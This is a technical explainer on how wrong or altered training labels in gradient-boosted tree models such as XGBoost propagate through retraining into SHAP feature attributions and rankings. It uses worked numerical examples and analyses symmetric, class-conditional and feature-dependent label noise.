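# How Stable SHAP Feature Attributions Are When the Training Labels of a Gradient-Boosted Tree Model Are Altered

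## Boosted trees, SHAP values and wrong labels

Gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that predict by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. They are among the most accurate methods for tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature of that case. XGBoost is a widely used program for training them. A model with hundreds of trees is too large to read, so analysts often describe it with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. They report the features with the largest values as the ones that matter.

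Each row used to train such a model needs a label, the recorded outcome, which is either a class (0 or 1) or a number. In most real datasets, some labels are wrong. If those errors had been corrected, or had occurred in other rows, training would have produced somewhat different trees and perhaps a different list of important features.

### How boosted trees predict

A decision tree is a series of nested tests on feature values, such as whether a patient is over 60. A row of data starts at the top, goes left or right at each test, and ends in a leaf. In XGBoost, every leaf holds a numerical score. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) defines the prediction for a row as the sum of the scores of the leaves it reaches, one leaf per tree.

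Training builds the trees in sequence. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that finding the best set of trees all at once is intractable, so training keeps the existing trees and adds the one that most improves the fit. Suppose a row has the label 10 and its prediction starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the row is alone in its leaf and that training doesn't penalize large scores. The first tree would then score the row at 10. XGBoost multiplies each new tree's scores by a shrinkage factor, 0.3 by default, so the tree adds only 3 and leaves an error of 7. The second tree fits that error and adds 2.1, the third adds 1.47, and the total gradually approaches 10.

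A leaf usually holds many rows and its score depends on all their errors, so one wrong label tends to change the score only slightly. But the label affects every round, because the error in each round is the gap between the label and the prediction so far. The labels also influence which splits a tree uses, since XGBoost picks splits by their gain, the improvement in the training objective.

For 0/1 labels, the sum of the leaf scores is on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), according to the manual page for XGBoost's *predict.xgb.Booster*. A logistic function then converts the sum into a probability p.

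### What a SHAP value is

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add to the winnings when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined.

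For a model, the features take the place of the members. Begin with no feature of the row known. The expected prediction is then just the average prediction, or baseline. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in the expected prediction at the moment of its arrival. That change depends on which features came earlier, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. With M features, the SHAP value of feature i for a row x is

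$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all features, and f_x(S) is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have each combination of symptoms, so the baseline is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, adding fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with fever also have a cough. Adding cough then raises it from 40 to 80. In this order fever adds 20 points and cough adds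 40, and in the other order cough adds 20 and fever adds 40. Each feature's SHAP value is the average, 30, and the two sum to 60, the prediction minus the baseline. When the researchers asked 34 people how they would divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split.

The sum always works out this way, a property called local accuracy. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) adds two more conditions. A feature that never changes the expected output must get an attribution of zero, and if a feature's contribution grows regardless of the other features, its attribution must not decrease. For a given definition of f_x, SHAP values are the only attributions that meet all three conditions.

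One more property does much of the work in tracing a label change through a model. SHAP values are linear: the SHAP values of a sum of functions are the sums of their SHAP values. A boosted model is a sum of trees, so an analyst can compute each tree's values separately and add them. Suppose a second tree adds 10 points of risk for cough alone. Its own SHAP value for cough is +5 when the patient coughs and −5 when not, and its value for fever is always 0. Adding these to the first tree's values gives the values for the pair:

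| Fever | Cough | First tree: fever, cough | Both trees: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |
| yes | no | 10, −30 | 10, −35 |
| no | yes | −30, 10 | −30, 15 |
| no | no | −10, −10 | −10, −15 |
| Mean absolute value | | 20, 20 | 20, 25 |

### TreeSHAP and unknown features

Applying the formula directly requires summing over every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The TreeSHAP algorithm computes the same values quickly for tree models by tracking what proportion of all subsets would flow into each leaf. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a prediction from a 1,000-tree XGBoost model with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Exactness matters more here than speed. Some other methods estimate SHAP values by random sampling and return slightly different answers each time. TreeSHAP has no sampling error,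 so if two models give different TreeSHAP values for the same row under the same settings, the models differ.

The settings need attention, though, because "the expected output when a feature is unknown" can be defined in more than one way. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) identifies this treatment of missing features as the difference between the two TreeSHAP algorithms. The SHAP package's documentation calls the options "interventional" and "tree_path_dependent".

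The interventional version fills in the unknown features from background data, a set of rows the analyst supplies, and averages the resulting predictions. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 such rows. The path-dependent version needs no background data. It follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an unknown feature, and weights each branch by the proportion of training rows that went down it.

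When features are correlated, the path-dependent and interventional versions can differ considerably. For example, the fever-and-cough tree could test fever first and be trained on ten patients: four with both symptoms, four with neither, one with only fever and one with only cough. The baseline is now 32. For a patient with both symptoms, when only fever is known, the path-dependent version gives an expected risk of 64 because four of the five patients with fever also cough. The interventional version, with the same ten patients as background, gives 40 because five of the ten patients cough. Averaged over both orders, the path-dependent values are 36 for fever and 12 for cough, while the interventional values are 24 each. Both pairs sum to 48, and both are exact. A comparison of models before and after a label change must therefore use the same version and the same background rows. By default,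 the software uses the interventional version when it receives background data and the path-dependent version otherwise, so it is easy to switch by accident.

### From values to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one row and one feature. To rank features for a whole model, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature over a set of rows, its global SHAP importance:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(r)}\bigr|$$

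The k features with the largest values form the top-k set. In the table above, fever and cough are tied at 20 with one tree, but with two trees cough has 25 and fever has 20.

Taking absolute values breaks the linearity. If the second tree had subtracted 10 points for cough instead of adding them, cough's four values would be 25, −25, 5 and −5, with a mean absolute value of 15. Contributions of opposite sign cancel within a row before the averaging, so a feature's importance in a sum of trees can differ from the sum of its importances in the individual trees. The average also combines how large an effect is with how common it is. In a model of mortality in the United States, Lundberg and colleagues found that blood protein had low global importance but a very large effect on the predicted risk of a few people.

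A feature's rank also depends on the scale of the model output being explained. For XGBoost classifiers, SHAP explains the log-odds by default, but the interventional version can also explain probabilities. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising them from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A feature that mainly pushes near-certain predictions closer to certainty can therefore rank high on the log-odds scale and low on the probability scale.

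### Labels act only through retraining

The calculation of a SHAP value uses a fitted model, the feature values of the row and some stand-in for the unknown features, but no labels. Scrambling every label in the test set would therefore make the measured accuracy fall sharply but leave the SHAP values unchanged. Editing the training labels also has no effect until someone retrains the model, which produces new trees with their own SHAP values.

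None of SHAP's formal guarantees covers that last step. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) points out that the guarantees assume a fixed model, and that even a slight change in the model can change the SHAP values substantially. Local accuracy and the other guarantees govern how a given model's prediction is divided among its features, but they don't limit how much that division can change from one trained model to the next.

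Training labels here include validation labels if they are used to decide when to stop adding trees, because they affect the model too. If a feature is computed from the labels, such as the average outcome in a patient's postcode, changing the labels also changes that feature's values.

Altering a row's label changes the SHAP values of a model's predictions only if the model is retrained, but it changes the SHAP values of the model's loss even without retraining. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and SHAP needs the row's label to divide it among the features. If a model gives a test row a 90% probability of being positive, the log loss is about 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0, so switching the label changes the SHAP values immediately. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP values of the loss to monitor a hospital model after deployment and see which features were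 adding to its errors. The usual importance ranking instead measures how much each feature contributes to the predictions.

### Where wrong labels come from

Label noise means errors in the recorded labels, whether they were already in the data or a researcher added them deliberately. Frénay and Kaban name insufficient information, expert mistakes and encoding errors among its causes. For example, a doctor might rely on a test that misses some cases, or a clerk might type the wrong diagnosis code. *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) adds disagreement among annotators who label the same sample, which makes the recorded label depend on whose answer was used.

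Cut-offs can produce wrong labels without anyone making a mistake. If a study labels patients as hypertensive when their systolic blood pressure is 140 mmHg or higher, a patient whose usual pressure is 138 will get that label on a day when the cuff reads 141. Patients whose usual pressure is 110 or 180 will almost never get the wrong label this way.

The effect of label errors on the trees depends on which rows have them. The flip rate, e, is the probability that a 0/1 label is switched.

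Under symmetric label noise, e is the same for every row. A clerk who enters the wrong label for one patient in fifty, at random, produces symmetric noise with e = 0.02. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) puts crowd workers' random mistakes in this category, using its statistical name, "noisy completely at random".

Under class-conditional label noise, positives and negatives have different flip rates, e₁ and e₀, but within each class the rate does not depend on the features. For example, a disease register might rely on a test that misses 20% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, at the same rates for young and old. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the usual condition that the two rates sum to less than 1. If they summed to exactly 1, actual positives and negatives would be equally likely to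 be labeled 1, so the label would give no information about the true class. One rate can exceed one half if the other is small enough.

Under feature-dependent label noise, e varies with the row's feature values. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. The blood-pressure cut-off is another example if any of the features tracks blood pressure, because the errors then cluster among patients near the cut-off. The same distinctions apply to numerical labels, except that each error has a size and direction instead of being a flip.

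Feature-dependent noise is probably the most realistic of these patterns in medicine and the hardest to imitate. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) left it out for that reason when they tested XGBoost on four datasets in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*. They used symmetric noise and "pair" noise, in which a class tends to be mistaken for one particular other class. With two classes and a single flip rate, pair noise is the same as symmetric noise, so their experiments on the two binary datasets cover only the simplest pattern.

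## How a changed label passes through the trees to the SHAP values

Before XGBoost builds a tree, it computes the first and second derivatives of each training row's loss with respect to the row's current prediction. These are called the gradient, g, and the Hessian, h. A changed label can alter the new tree's splits and leaf scores, and therefore the SHAP values, only through g and h.

### From the label to the leaf

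For 0/1 labels the usual loss is logistic loss. Differentiating the formula in XGBoost's introduction gives

$$g = p - y, \qquad h = p(1-p)$$

where y is the label and p is the probability the model currently predicts. Switching y from 1 to 0 raises g by exactly 1, whatever p is, and leaves h alone. For numerical labels with squared error (halved, so that the constants drop out), g is the prediction minus the label and h is 1.

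XGBoost then adds up the gradients and Hessians of the rows in each leaf. With G and H for the two sums, the leaf's score is

$$w = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

The constant λ, 1 by default, shrinks scores toward zero. Flipping one label changes G by 1, so it changes the score by 1/(H+λ). If every row has p = 0.5, and therefore h = 0.25, a flip changes the score by 0.5 in a leaf of 4 rows, where H is 1, and by about 0.01 in a leaf of 400 rows, where H is 100. The default shrinkage factor of 0.3 reduces these changes to 0.15 and 0.003 on the log-odds scale.

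However, the effect of a flip depends on a leaf's H rather than its number of rows. A row with p = 0.01 has an h of only about 0.01, so a leaf of 100 such rows has H close to 1, and one flip moves its score as far as it would in a leaf of four undecided rows. Datasets with rare outcomes are therefore more exposed to single wrong labels than one would expect from their row counts. By default, XGBoost doesn't allow splits that would leave a side with H below 1, according to its parameter guide. With the splits held fixed, this limits the direct effect of one flip on a leaf to at most 0.15 per tree. Errors in numerical labels have no such limit. If a clerk types 500 instead of 50 for one row in a leaf of nine, the leaf's score rises by 45 before shrinkage.

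### Two flips that change a split

The same sums determine the splits. For any group of rows, let Q = G²/(H+λ). If a split sends the rows of a group to a left side and a right side, its gain is

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q_{\text{left}} + Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{undivided}}) - \gamma$$

where γ is a fixed charge for adding a leaf, 0 by default. XGBoost computes the gain of candidate splits on every available feature and keeps the largest. (The pseudocode in Chen and Guestrin omits the factor of one half, which doubles the numbers but doesn't change which split is best.)

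In an example with 100 rows, half are positive, p = 0.5 for every row, and λ = 1. Feature A splits the rows into two groups of 50, with 40 positives on the left and 10 on the right. Each positive has a gradient of −0.5 and each negative +0.5, so G is −15 on the left and +15 on the right, and H is 12.5 on each side. Each side contributes 225/13.5 = 16.67 and the undivided group contributes 0, so the gain is ½(16.67 + 16.67 − 0) = 16.67. Feature B also splits the rows 50/50, but with 39 positives on the left and 11 on the right. Its gain is only 14.52, so the tree splits on A.

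Now flip one positive that lies on A's left and B's right, and then one negative that lies on A's right and B's left:

| Labels | Positives by A (left, right) | Positives by B (left, right) | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 10 | 39, 11 | 16.67 | 14.52 |
| After the first flip | 39, 10 | 39, 10 | 15.57 | 15.57 |
| After both flips | 39, 11 | 40, 10 | 14.52 | 16.67 |

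The first flip makes A and B tie exactly, and the second puts B ahead. In a tree with only one split, A's SHAP value before the flips is +0.33 or −0.33 on every row, and B's is 0. After them, all the attribution goes to B, and A's SHAP value is 0 on every row.

The predictions change much less. The two leaf scores are still +0.33 and −0.33, so a row on the same side of both features keeps its prediction. If A and B agree on 90 of the 100 rows, the predicted probability for the other 10 moves from 58% to 42% or the reverse. Accuracy against the original labels drops from 80% to 78%, so an analyst who tracked only accuracy would miss the reversal in the feature ranking.

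These two flips were chosen to do damage, and random ones would rarely do as much. Flipping a row where A and B agree changes both gains by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changes. To count the harmful flips, suppose that three of the five rows on A's left and B's right are positive, and that three of the five on A's right and B's left are negative. Flipping a label helps B relative to A only in those six rows. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of rows to flip, 15 give B the larger gain and another 540 produce a tie. In a tie, something other than the labels has to determine which feature is chosen. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) describes two equally predictive features, either of which can take the split depending on the random seed.

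### Gradual changes and jumps

A label change can therefore affect the SHAP values in two ways. If every split stays the same, only the leaf scores change, and the SHAP values change in proportion. In the first fever-and-cough example, suppose altered labels lower the leaf score of 80 to 76. The SHAP values for a patient with both symptoms then go from 30 each to 28.5 each. The values for a patient with neither symptom go from −10 each to −9.5 each. That patient never reaches the altered leaf, but the leaf's score is included in the average prediction used when a symptom is unknown. No SHAP value can change by more than the leaf score did, as long as the weights used for the unknown features stay the same.

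If a split changes, the credit can go to a different feature. The tree keeps choosing A while its lead over B shrinks, then switches to B once B overtakes it. Some changes to a split have a smaller effect. For example, when the best threshold for age moves from 60 to 62, the credit stays with age and the SHAP values change mainly for patients between the two thresholds.

XGBoost's "refresh" updater can separate the two effects. It recalculates an existing model's leaf scores on new data without changing the splits. Running it on the altered labels shows the gradual part of the change in SHAP values. The rest of the difference from a fully retrained model comes from altered splits and their consequences.

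Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, tested several methods for finding the training rows that most affect a given prediction, using four boosting programs, including XGBoost. Leave-one-out changes a row and retrains from scratch, so the splits can change. LeafRefit changes the row but keeps every split and recalculates only the leaf scores. The researchers used each method to select 0.1% to 2% of the training rows, edited the labels of those rows, retrained the model fully and measured how much the loss rose on the test row. LeafRefit ranked best, even though full retraining could change the splits that it holds fixed, and leave-one-out did poorly.

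Brophy and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that suggests why, deleting rows instead of relabeling them. Leave-one-out correctly found the most influential row, but deleting the two rows it ranked highest had less effect on average than deleting only the first. After one deletion, a model trained with LightGBM, another boosting program, already grouped the training rows into leaves differently. Evidently the effects of split changes don't add up the way small changes to leaf scores do. One could reasonably expect the same of SHAP values, since they depend on the same trees, but Brophy and colleagues measured loss, not feature attributions.

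### How later trees inherit the change

The second tree fits the errors left by the first, and those errors have changed for every row that shared a leaf with the altered one. Brophy and colleagues call the result a cascade effect. These rows' new predictions change the scores of the leaves they fall into in the second tree, which changes the predictions of the other rows in those leaves, and so on.

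Later trees partly correct the effect of a changed label. Suppose a positive row is wrongly labeled 0 and lowers the score of its leaf. The predictions for its correctly labeled positive neighbors are then too low, so their gradients push the scores back up in the next tree. The mislabeled row's gradient still pushes the scores down. If its p is 0.9, its gradient is 0.9 instead of the −0.1 that the correct label would give. Later trees can fit both the row and its neighbors only by separating them with splits that might use features unrelated to the outcome.

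Eisenbürger and colleagues observed this gradual fitting in XGBoost on Covertype, a dataset with seven forest types. At first the model mostly predicted the true classes despite the wrong labels. Predictions that matched the wrong labels became more common with each round, and were as common as correct ones after about 60 rounds under 10% pair noise and about 95 under symmetric noise. By the tenth round, the gradients of mislabeled rows were on average 1.5 times as large as those of clean rows. The researchers tracked predictions and gradients, not SHAP values, but the timing suggests that wrong labels lead to splits of their own most often in the late trees.

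Later trees can also soften a jump. If training continues with one-split trees in the example of features A and B, the second tree splits on A again, with a gain of 8.98 against 8.70. By then A has explained most of what it can, and the third tree splits on B. The global SHAP importances develop as follows:

| Number of trees | Original labels (A, B) | After two flips (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0 | 0, 0.33 |
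| 3 | 0.58, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.58 |
| Very many | 0.97, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.97 |

The ranking reverses in every row of the table because the two flips exchange the roles of A and B in the dataset. But A's share of total importance under the original labels falls from 100% to 74% and then to 63%, so the flips shift a smaller share of it from A to B. This is a very small example, and with many correlated features an early advantage can instead persist over many trees.

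Labels can also affect the model before the first tree is built. For some objectives, XGBoost estimates a starting prediction from the data. If that prediction is the share of positives, flipping one label among 100 rows moves it by one percentage point and slightly shifts every row's first gradient. In the two-flip example, the shifts cancel. An analyst can exclude this effect by fixing the starting prediction with the base_score setting.

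### Branch weights in path-dependent TreeSHAP

In the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a changed label can also affect the SHAP values through the branch weights, which come from the training data. Lundberg and colleagues defined those weights by counting rows, but XGBoost's code measures how much data a node covers by its sum of Hessians, according to XGBoost's reference page for node statistics. Loading the model into the SHAP package doesn't avoid the Hessian weights, because the package calls XGBoost's own implementation for path-dependent values on XGBoost models, as Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*.

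With squared error, every Hessian is 1 and the two definitions agree. With logistic loss, rows with confident predictions count for less. Suppose a late tree sends 50 rows with p = 0.5 to the left and 50 rows with p = 0.9 to the right. The Hessian sums are 12.5 and 4.5, so the left branch gets a weight of 74% although it holds half the rows. If wrong labels had kept the predictions on the right at 0.8, the right branch's sum would be 8 and the left branch's weight would be 61%. The SHAP values would then differ even if the split and both leaf scores were the same. The interventional version takes its proportions from the background rows, so its weights don't depend on the Hessians.

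The order of the splits also matters, because path-dependent SHAP can give different explanations for equivalent trees, as Wettenstein and colleagues point out. Suppose the first tree in the two-flip example has two levels, splitting on A and then, on each side, on B. A tree that split on B first would have the same four leaves and make the same predictions. With the training rows as background, the interventional importances are 0.21 for A and 0.14 for B, whichever split comes first. The path-dependent importances are 0.27 for A and 0.10 for B with A at the top. The two flips put B at the top and swap the importances of A and B under both measures, so A's importance falls by 0.07 under the interventional measure and by 0.17 under the path-dependent one. Part of the apparent instability in a path-dependent ranking can therefore come from a reordering of splits that hardly changes the predictions.

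### Training settings that raise or lower the sensitivity

The formulas imply whether most of XGBoost's settings would strengthen or weaken a changed label's effect on the SHAP values. These are deductions, and measured effects on a real model's SHAP ranking could differ. The exception is early stopping, which Eisenbürger and colleagues tested with altered labels, but they measured accuracy rather than SHAP values.

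Greater depth should usually make SHAP values more sensitive to flipped labels. A tree of the default depth of 6 can contain 63 splits, most of them chosen by comparing features on small subsets of the rows, where a few flips can change which feature has the highest gain. The leaves also hold fewer rows. But depth can reduce sensitivity too. In the two-level tree above, the second level allowed a split on B, so the flips moved only part of the credit between the features.

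A higher minimum for H in each leaf (min_child_weight) should lower sensitivity. Raising it from 1 to 10 means that a leaf needs at least 40 rows when their predicted probabilities are all 0.5, and it cuts the largest direct effect of one flipped label from 0.15 to 0.03.

The learning rate (the shrinkage factor) and λ do less to stabilize a ranking than they seem to. Both shrink the effect of a flip, but they shrink the leaf's score by the same factor. In A's left leaf, where G is −15, one flip changes the score by a fifteenth under any learning rate and λ. A ranking depends only on relative sizes, so shrinking every leaf equally doesn't change it. λ helps mainly because it shrinks leaves with a small H more. Raising it from 1 to 10 leaves a leaf with H = 1 only 18% of its former score, while a leaf with H = 100 keeps 92%, so the small, easily disturbed leaves contribute less to the total.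 A lower learning rate helps if the analyst also trains more trees, because each choice of split then determines a smaller share of the credit.

Raising γ removes weak splits, including many that exist only to fit wrong labels. It also creates a new threshold, where a small change in the labels can add or remove a split. With γ = 16, the original labels in the two-flip example still produce a split on A. After the first flip, neither feature's gain reaches 16, so the tree has no splits.

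Limiting the number of candidate thresholds should make the choice among them more stable. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) derives this for boosted trees when rows are added or deleted, showing that the best candidate tends to beat the second best by a wider margin when there are fewer candidates. *DynFrs* (2024) makes the same argument for randomized forests. In XGBoost, max_bin controls the number of candidates and defaults to 256. Lowering it probably stabilizes SHAP rankings only modestly, since neighboring thresholds on one feature credit the same feature.

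Random sampling of rows or columns should turn some jumps into gradual changes. If each tree uses a random half of the rows, A will have the larger gain in some trees and B in others, and a few flips will shift the proportion instead of reversing every choice. Sampling half the columns for each tree leaves A out of about half the trees, and B can receive the attribution there. However, sampling also makes the SHAP values vary with the random seed. XGBoost's "gradient_based" row sampling could make the SHAP values less stable, because it selects rows with a probability proportional to √(g² + λh²). For a row with p = 0.95, that quantity is about 14 times as large with a label of 0 as with a label of 1, so the option favors rows whose labels contradict the model's predictions.

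Early stopping ends training before the trees have fitted most of the wrong labels. Eisenbürger and colleagues found that it improved performance under label noise, and that without it accuracy on clean test data fell as training went on, faster under pair noise than under symmetric noise. The late trees that early stopping removes are also the most likely to split on irrelevant features, so removing them should help the SHAP ranking. But it also leaves fewer later trees to even out the credit between features like A and B. If the validation labels contain errors too, those errors can change the round at which training stops, which adds or removes several trees at once.

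## What different patterns of label error do to SHAP values

When many labels are wrong in a systematic way, which features gain or lose attribution depends on the pattern of the errors, which can't be seen by following one label through the trees. The effect of this pattern is easiest to see in an ideal case, with unlimited training data and a model that learns the recorded outcome exactly. Any change in the SHAP values then comes from the pattern, regardless of which rows are mislabeled. Real datasets are finite, so their SHAP values also vary randomly.

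### Errors unrelated to the features

Let q(x) be the probability that a row with features x is truly positive, and q̃(x) the probability that its recorded label is 1. A row can get a recorded 1 in two ways. Either it is positive and keeps its label, which has probability (1−e₁)q(x), or it is negative and its label is switched, which has probability e₀(1−q(x)). Under class-conditional label noise the sum is

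$$\tilde q(x) = (1-e_1)\,q(x) + e_0\,(1-q(x)) = (1-e_0-e_1)\,q(x) + e_0$$

and under symmetric noise, where both rates equal e, it is

$$\tilde q(x) = (1-2e)\,q(x) + e$$

Both formulas are well known. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) gives both, and *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) credits the symmetric one to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues. These works are about training classifiers, but the consequences for SHAP values and rankings below are deductions from the formulas.

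In both cases, the recorded probability is the true probability multiplied by one constant, plus another. SHAP values are linear, so the multiplier applies to every SHAP value, while the added constant only moves the baseline:

$$\tilde\phi_i = (1-e_0-e_1)\,\phi_i$$

For example, the disease register that misses 20% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people has a multiplier of 0.79. A feature that added 10 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk now adds 7.9. All the other SHAP values shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of features doesn't change.

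Econometricians have a similar result for regression. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) cites a 1998 proof by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton that when errors are unrelated to the covariates, marginal effects differ from the true ones in proportion to the sum of the two error rates.

The result for SHAP depends on three assumptions. First, the two error rates must sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, every SHAP value is 0. If they sum to more, as when all the 0s and 1s are swapped, every SHAP value changes sign because the multiplier is negative, but the ranking by mean absolute value stays the same. Second, the feature distribution, the explained rows and the background data must not change, so the result doesn't cover deleting suspect rows instead of relabeling them. Third, the treatment of unknown features must not depend on the labels. This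 excludes path-dependent TreeSHAP for XGBoost classifiers, because its branch weights come from the Hessians, which depend on the labels.

Label errors that don't change the SHAP ranking can still affect classification. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that symmetric noise does not bias learning under mild conditions, while class-conditional noise does. With the register's error rates, a patient whose true risk is 50% has a recorded risk of 40.5%, so a rule that flags everyone above 50% would miss some patients it should flag. The SHAP ranking on the probability scale would still be the same as with perfect labels.

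### Why the log-odds ranking can change

On the log-odds scale, the default for XGBoost classifiers, the ideal model outputs ln(q̃/(1−q̃)). This is not a linear function of the true log-odds, so the common multiplier no longer applies.

Symmetric noise keeps every recorded probability between e and 1−e. With a flip rate of 10%, the recorded log-odds therefore can't go above 2.20 or below −2.20, however certain the true outcome is. Differences between near-certain outcomes almost disappear, while differences near 50% shrink only slightly. For a small change in the true log-odds, the recorded log-odds change by the fraction

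$$\frac{(1-2e)\,q(1-q)}{\tilde q(1-\tilde q)}$$

With e = 0.1, this is 80% for a row with q = 0.5 and only 8% for a row with q = 0.99.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a dataset has two groups. In group 1, feature A moves the true log-odds from 2 to 6, and feature B has no effect. In group 2, B moves them from −0.5 to 0.5, and A has no effect. A, B and group membership are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the effect of A on the log-odds in group 1 shrinks from 4 to 0.76, and the effect of B in group 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.79, so B now ranks above A.

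Each feature's global SHAP importance is a quarter of its gap. For A, this is the average of SHAP values that are three eighths of the gap in group 1, where A matters, and one eighth in group 2, where A still gets some credit because the group is not yet known in some orderings. The same reasoning applies to B.

| Feature | Log-odds, true labels | Log-odds, e = 0.1 | Probability, true labels | Probability, e = 0.1 |
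|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 2.00 | 0.898 | 0.220 | 0.176 |
| A | 1.00 | 0.190 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.061 | 0.049 |

On the log-odds scale, A starts with four times B's importance and ends with slightly less than B. The order changes at a flip rate of about 9%, but much of A's decline happens earlier. Flipping 1% of the labels cuts A's gap from 4 to 2.45, while B's gap only falls to 0.98. On the probability scale, B leads A before and after the flips, and all three importances shrink by exactly 20%.

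The four combinations of group and relevant feature have true log-odds of −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 6, and their recorded log-odds are in the same order. A measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk would therefore show no harm from this noise in the ideal case, even though the feature ranking has changed.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) both report that the ranking of features by SHAP value can depend on which model output is explained, even without label noise. Label noise can also change the ranking on one output scale but not on the other.

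When an outcome is rare, a low rate of false positives can disturb a log-odds ranking far more than a much higher rate of missed cases, provided that neither kind of error depends on the features. Suppose a feature raises the true risk of a disease from 0.1% to 1%, a log-odds gap of 2.31. If 20% of cases are missed at random, both recorded risks fall by a fifth and the gap is still 2.31. If every case is recorded but 1% of healthy people are wrongly labeled as having the disease, the recorded risks are about 1.1% and 2.0%, and the gap falls to 0.60.

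Label noise can also change the shape of the relationship the model has to learn. *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the features. It found that the method had no robustness to symmetric flips even when its assumptions held for the true labels, because the recorded log-odds are no longer linear. Boosted trees can fit the flattened curve, but they need interactions to do so. If two features each add 3 to the true log-odds, the second adds less to the recorded log-odds once the first has brought them close to the ceiling set by the flips.

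### Errors that depend on the features

When the error rates vary with the features, the recorded probability is

$$\tilde q(x) = (1-e_0(x)-e_1(x))\,q(x) + e_0(x)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this formula, and *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) derives it step by step. Subtracting the true probability leaves the error pattern, the proportion of rows with features x that are false positives minus the proportion that are missed positives:

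$$\delta(x) = e_0(x)\,(1-q(x)) - e_1(x)\,q(x)$$

By linearity, each feature's SHAP value on the probability scale is its true value plus its SHAP value for δ. A feature that influences who gets a wrong label therefore generally receives credit for that influence, even if it has no effect on the outcome.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of people, regardless of how often they see a doctor. Medical records include 90% of cases among people who see one often and 50% among people who rarely do, with no false positives, so the recorded rates are 18% and 10%. If half the population are frequent visitors, the baseline is 14%, and visit frequency gets a SHAP value of +4 percentage points for frequent visitors and −4 for the rest. With correct labels, its SHAP value would be 0 for everyone.

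Visit frequency can even rank above a real cause. Suppose a risk factor, unrelated to clinic visits, is present in half the population and raises the true risk from 16% to 24%. With perfect labels, its global importance is 4 points. With the recorded labels, which catch only 70% of cases on average, its importance falls to 2.8 points, and visit frequency has an importance of 4 points. Using the log-odds scale would not remove visit frequency's false importance, because the recorded rates of 18% and 10% also differ on that scale. More data would only let the model learn the false difference more precisely.

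If the analyst leaves visit frequency out of the model, features correlated with it, such as age or distance from a clinic, can receive the attribution it would have had. Removing it helps fully only if it is unrelated to all the remaining features. In that case, the model learns from records that include 70% of cases regardless of the other features, and every SHAP value on the probability scale shrinks by 30%.

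*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how such labels arise in hospitals. Researchers often treat untested patients as negative. In the paper's model, tests are accurate and doctors order them based on a patient's group and features. The probability of a positive label is therefore the probability of disease multiplied by the chance of being tested, so SHAP values reflect doctors' testing decisions as well as the disease. Chang and colleagues studied the accuracy of predictions for different patient groups and did not compute SHAP values, but they warn that proxies for a group can remain among the features after the group itself is removed.

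*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, and explains them as signs of heavy use of health care. The clinic-visit mechanism would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove label error, because people screened for colon cancer also tend to be older and may really have more strokes.

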